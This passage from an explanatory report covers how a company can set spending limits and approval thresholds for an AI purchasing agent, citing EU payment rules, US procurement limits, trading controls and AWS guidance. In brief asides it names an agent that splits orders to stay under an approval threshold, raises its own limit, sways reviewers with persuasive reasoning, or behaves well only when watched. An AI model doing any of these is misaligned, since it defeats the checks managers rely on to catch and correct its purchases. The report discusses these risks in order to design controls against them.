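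These counters restart when the customer authenticates, not at midnight. The example company could similarly limit the total value of small orders placed since a manager last read the list. With a limit of $3,000, an agent working normally would stop after about two hours, and one that had begun ordering too much would stop sooner.

The payment limits apply to agents too. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, agent-initiated payments in the EU remain subject to the existing authentication rules and have no special regime. When a provider does apply strong authentication, the code must be specific to the amount and the payee, and changing either makes it invalid. A person can also authenticate a batch of payments with a code that covers the total and the named payees. A manager could then approve a morning's purchases together without letting the agent change them.

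For a consumer's agent, this works as a legal spending threshold of €500 or less, with exceptions for trusted payees and repeat payments of the same amount. A company may not have this protection, because businesses that pay through dedicated corporate systems can be exempt if the authorities accept that those systems are equally secure.

Another reason not to copy the figures directly is that the EU's rates measure fraudulent or unauthorised payments. If an agent with permission to buy gloves mistakenly orders eight cartons instead of one, these statistics probably wouldn't include the error. The example company would have to count such orders itself.

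The exemptions may soon change. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents national governments, adopted its position on a new Payment Services Regulation on October 29, 2026, by 27 votes to none. Parliament still had to vote at the beginning of November. The regulation's measures will start to apply 18 to 21 months after official publication, according to *Ue*, a report by the news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor.

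The April 2026 text from the Council of the EU (2026) leaves the new exemptions to the EBA, which would have a year after the regulation enters into force to submit draft standards. The EBA could base the exemptions on the level of fraud risk, the amount, how often the payment recurs, the payment channel and whether the payer is a consumer. The €100, €250 and €500 limits could therefore be kept, changed or removed.

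The text also requires strong authentication when a customer raises a spending limit remotely, which would help stop an agent from raising its own limit.

### Purchasing and trading limits

US federal agencies have simpler rules for purchases below the micro-purchase threshold. Staff can make these purchases with a government card, according to the Congressional Research Service. The threshold rose from $10,000 to $15,000 to adjust for inflation (Federal Register, 2025), and the government's *Table of effective dates for MPT and SAT* dates the change to October 1, 2025.

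This limit doesn't rise for an agency with a good record, as the EU's payment limits do. Adjusting it for inflation still makes sense, because rising wages make each review more expensive and an unchanged threshold gradually holds more routine purchases for review. The limit is also higher for certain urgent needs, at $25,000 inside the United States and $40,000 outside. The formula would support that too, because delay does more harm in an emergency.

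Federal rules forbid agencies to split a purchase into smaller ones to stay below the threshold. An agent might do this without intending to cheat. If it has learned that orders above $500 take hours and somebody tells it to get 60 cartons of gloves today, it might place eight separate orders to avoid the delay.

Software could enforce a ban on splitting purchases by adding together recent orders that serve the same need. For example, it could add up a week's orders for the same product and apply the $500 threshold to the total. Regular supplies would need a higher threshold, based on how much the company normally uses. Adding up all orders from the same supplier would flag too many legitimate ones, since the example company may send a single supplier 50 a day.

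In a survey cited by PYMNTS, 57% of chief financial officers said they require either two approvals or a callback confirmation for outgoing payments. The figure covers payments in general, not what companies allow agents to spend.

The threshold formula can also show when a second approval is worth its cost. Suppose each manager catches 60% of mistakes and they work independently. The first manager misses 40% of mistakes, and the second catches 60% of those, which is 24% of all mistakes. If the other figures stay the same as before, the first review is worthwhile above about $1,300 and the second above about $3,300, or 2.5 times as much.

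Creighton University's signing limits from 1993 have the same ratio, with a vice president's signature at $10,000 and another's at $25,000. This is probably a coincidence, since such limits usually follow a company's hierarchy. The calculation also assumes that the two managers decide independently. If the second approves whatever the first has approved, the second signature only adds delay. Calling the supplier back on a known phone number may be more useful because it draws on different information.

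Financial trading needs automatic limits because people are too slow to approve each order. SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires US brokers with access to an exchange to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look mistaken because of their price, size or repetition. Knight Capital had a limit on its account, but no software enforced it.

The EU's rules on algorithmic trading require limits on order value, order volume, price and the number of messages. They also require a trading system to switch itself off after a preset number of repeated trades, until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This works like a time-based hand-off, but is triggered by the number of trades instead of elapsed time. A firm can submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only in exceptional circumstances, after its risk staff have checked the order and a designated person has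 authorised it.

Neither the American nor the European trading rules set a standard limit. A limit that suits a large bank would be useless for a small broker, so each firm has to choose its own and be ready to justify it. The example company has to do the same.

### Guidance written for AI agents

Under the framework from Singapore's IMDA, organisations set their own threshold for payments. The second edition of the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes human oversight and the ability to interrupt an agent among its ten principles for managing agents, and describes governance for agents as only beginning to emerge.

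Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, including by overriding or stopping them. It sets no spending limit. The high-risk list covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so it wouldn't normally include an agent that buys office supplies. The original application date was August 2, 2026, but the European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, so a company with a high-risk system would need to check which date applies.

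NIST, the US standards agency, asks organisations in its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* to define and document their processes for human oversight. The framework doesn't set amounts either.

More practical advice comes from AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, which sorts actions into tiers:

| Action | AWS's baseline |
|---|---|
| Reading data | No approval |
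| Low-risk changes | One reviewer |
| Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders | Stricter approval, for example by several reviewers or through a separate channel |

If applied literally, this baseline would send all 200 of the example company's daily orders to a person, because every one is a payment. AWS itself warns that routing everything through people produces "rubber-stamp approvals". Its solution for routine work is a standing approval, which lets similar actions go ahead without another request. Each approval should be limited to a specific command, set of values or resource, and the company should be able to revoke it. For riskier actions, AWS recommends forbidding standing approvals or requiring someone to reconfirm them on a schedule.

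The example company could give its agent standing approval to buy toner from the usual supplier for up to $100 an order, and have a manager renew the approval every month. A standing approval for all office supplies would be too broad. AWS advises against such open-ended approvals because they remove human oversight from a whole class of actions.

AWS also recommends considering the circumstances of each request, such as the time of day, how often the agent has made similar requests, and any recent anomalies. These factors change *p* in the formula. If the purchasing agent normally stops at five in the afternoon, a $200 order at three in the morning is more likely to be wrong than one at noon, so its threshold should be lower. Like AP2, AWS leaves the final decision to ordinary code, though a language model can contribute to the classification.

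AWS recommends showing reviewers the agent's chain of reasoning along with the proposed action, the data behind it and its possible consequences. Including the reasoning seems questionable, because a persuasive explanation could win over a manager. Claude Code's auto mode avoids this danger by withholding explanations from its reviewing model. The example company could show the manager the original request and the supplier's terms first, with the agent's explanation below them.

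Product documentation gives some spending limits for agents, such as the $100 session budget in AWS's sample code and Fireblocks' limit of about one dollar for tiny payments. But these amounts come without measured error rates, so a company can't use them to decide whether its own agent should have a higher or lower limit.

### Starting low and measuring

A new agent has no record, so the company has to guess *p* and should guess high. If it assumes that 5% of orders are wrong and keeps the other figures from the first example, the formula gives a threshold of $200. If the manager then gets too many requests, the company can start the agent on fewer kinds of purchase instead of raising the threshold.

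The controls then provide the data for a better estimate:

| Input | How the company can measure it |
|---|---|
| Chance of a mistake below the threshold | Wrong orders that managers find at check-ins |
| Chance of a mistake above the threshold | Correct refusals, adjusted for mistakes the manager missed |
| Share of the value lost | Refunds, returns and cancellation fees |
| Catch rate | Fake wrong orders that the company plants |
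| Cost of a review | Reading time, delays and good orders that the manager refused |

The adjustment in the second row can be large. Suppose the manager correctly refuses three of 200 held orders, which suggests an error rate of 1.5%. If planted orders show that the manager catches only 60% of mistakes, there were probably about five, so the error rate is 2.5%. With a $4 review and half the value at stake, the threshold should then be about $530 instead of $890. Three refusals are too few for a precise estimate, which is another reason to choose the lower threshold.

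Refused orders also need checking, because if 15 out of 20 turn out to be fine, the agent may be doing well and the approval requests may be unclear. AWS recommends reviewing approval data periodically for signs of fatigue or inefficiency and adjusting the tiers accordingly.

The company should raise limits one category at a time. Suppose managers check 1,500 toner orders and find no mistakes. By the 3/*n* rule, the error rate for toner is probably below 0.2%. If the supplier also accepts cancellations for a 10% fee, the formula gives a threshold of $25,000. If none of the 1,500 orders was above $300, that limit would be far too high, because the record contains no evidence about larger orders. A more cautious rule would let the company at most double the toner limit, then wait for a record of orders in the new range before raising it again.

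Raising a limit also removes a source of information. If the threshold goes from $500 to $1,000, the manager no longer sees orders between $500 and $1,000 before the agent places them. The company can still hold a random one in ten of these orders for review, so that it notices if the error rate rises.

### Lowering a limit

EU payment providers must immediately report a fraud rate above the permitted level, but they lose their exemption for that range of payments only if the rate stays too high for two consecutive quarters. They can regain it after one quarter at or below the permitted rate, once they have notified the authorities and provided evidence.

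This may suit a bank with millions of customers, whose fraud rate could rise briefly and then return to normal. It is too slow for a purchasing agent, which can repeat a new mistake hundreds of times in a week. The company should lower the limit on the day it discovers a serious error, find the cause, and raise the limit again only after a period of clean orders. It can confine the change to the affected category, so that it doesn't hold every order for paper because of a wrong product code for gloves.

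Changing the model is a reason to lower limits even if nothing has gone wrong. The old model's record doesn't show how often the new one makes mistakes. The new model may be better on average and still fail on orders that the old one handled well, for instance because it interprets "a box of 12" differently. New instructions, tools and suppliers can have the same effect.

A new model's track record on small orders doesn't take long to build. The example company's agent places 300 orders in a day and a half, and 300 without a mistake would show that the error rate is probably below 1%. Checking them would take ten hours at two minutes each. The company could reduce the risk further by giving the new model last month's requests in a test environment and comparing its orders with those that managers accepted. This would reveal many differences before the new model spent any money.

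### Why a good record on small orders isn't enough

Building a record for large orders takes much longer. If the agent proposes only two orders a day above $500, it needs 150 working days to reach 300 orders. Showing an error rate below 0.2% would take 750 working days, or about three years. Most companies will have changed the model several times by then.

Even a long record of accurate small orders may be weak evidence that an agent can handle large ones, because large orders can involve different decisions. Buying a $60 box of gloves mostly requires the right product code and quantity. A $20,000 order may require the agent to read a contract, compare delivery terms and check whether the department has the budget.

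A dishonest supplier can also build trust by delivering correctly for months before sending a large false invoice. The agent's own good behaviour may be misleading too if it depends on being watched, and a few obvious test orders wouldn't show whether it does. Bengio and colleagues consider it a priority to develop evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested.

An agent that often confuses cartons with single items on $60 orders will probably do the same on $6,000 orders, so a bad record on small orders is a good reason to keep limits low. A good record is weaker evidence for raising them, because it rules out some common failures but not those that occur only in larger or more complicated purchases.

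Under the EU's payment rules, even a provider with almost no fraud can't use the fraud-rate exemption for a payment above €500. The example company could similarly let the threshold for each category rise with experience, but only to a fixed maximum, perhaps $2,000. A manager would have to approve every order above that, and the company would raise the maximum only if it could afford to lose the larger amount.
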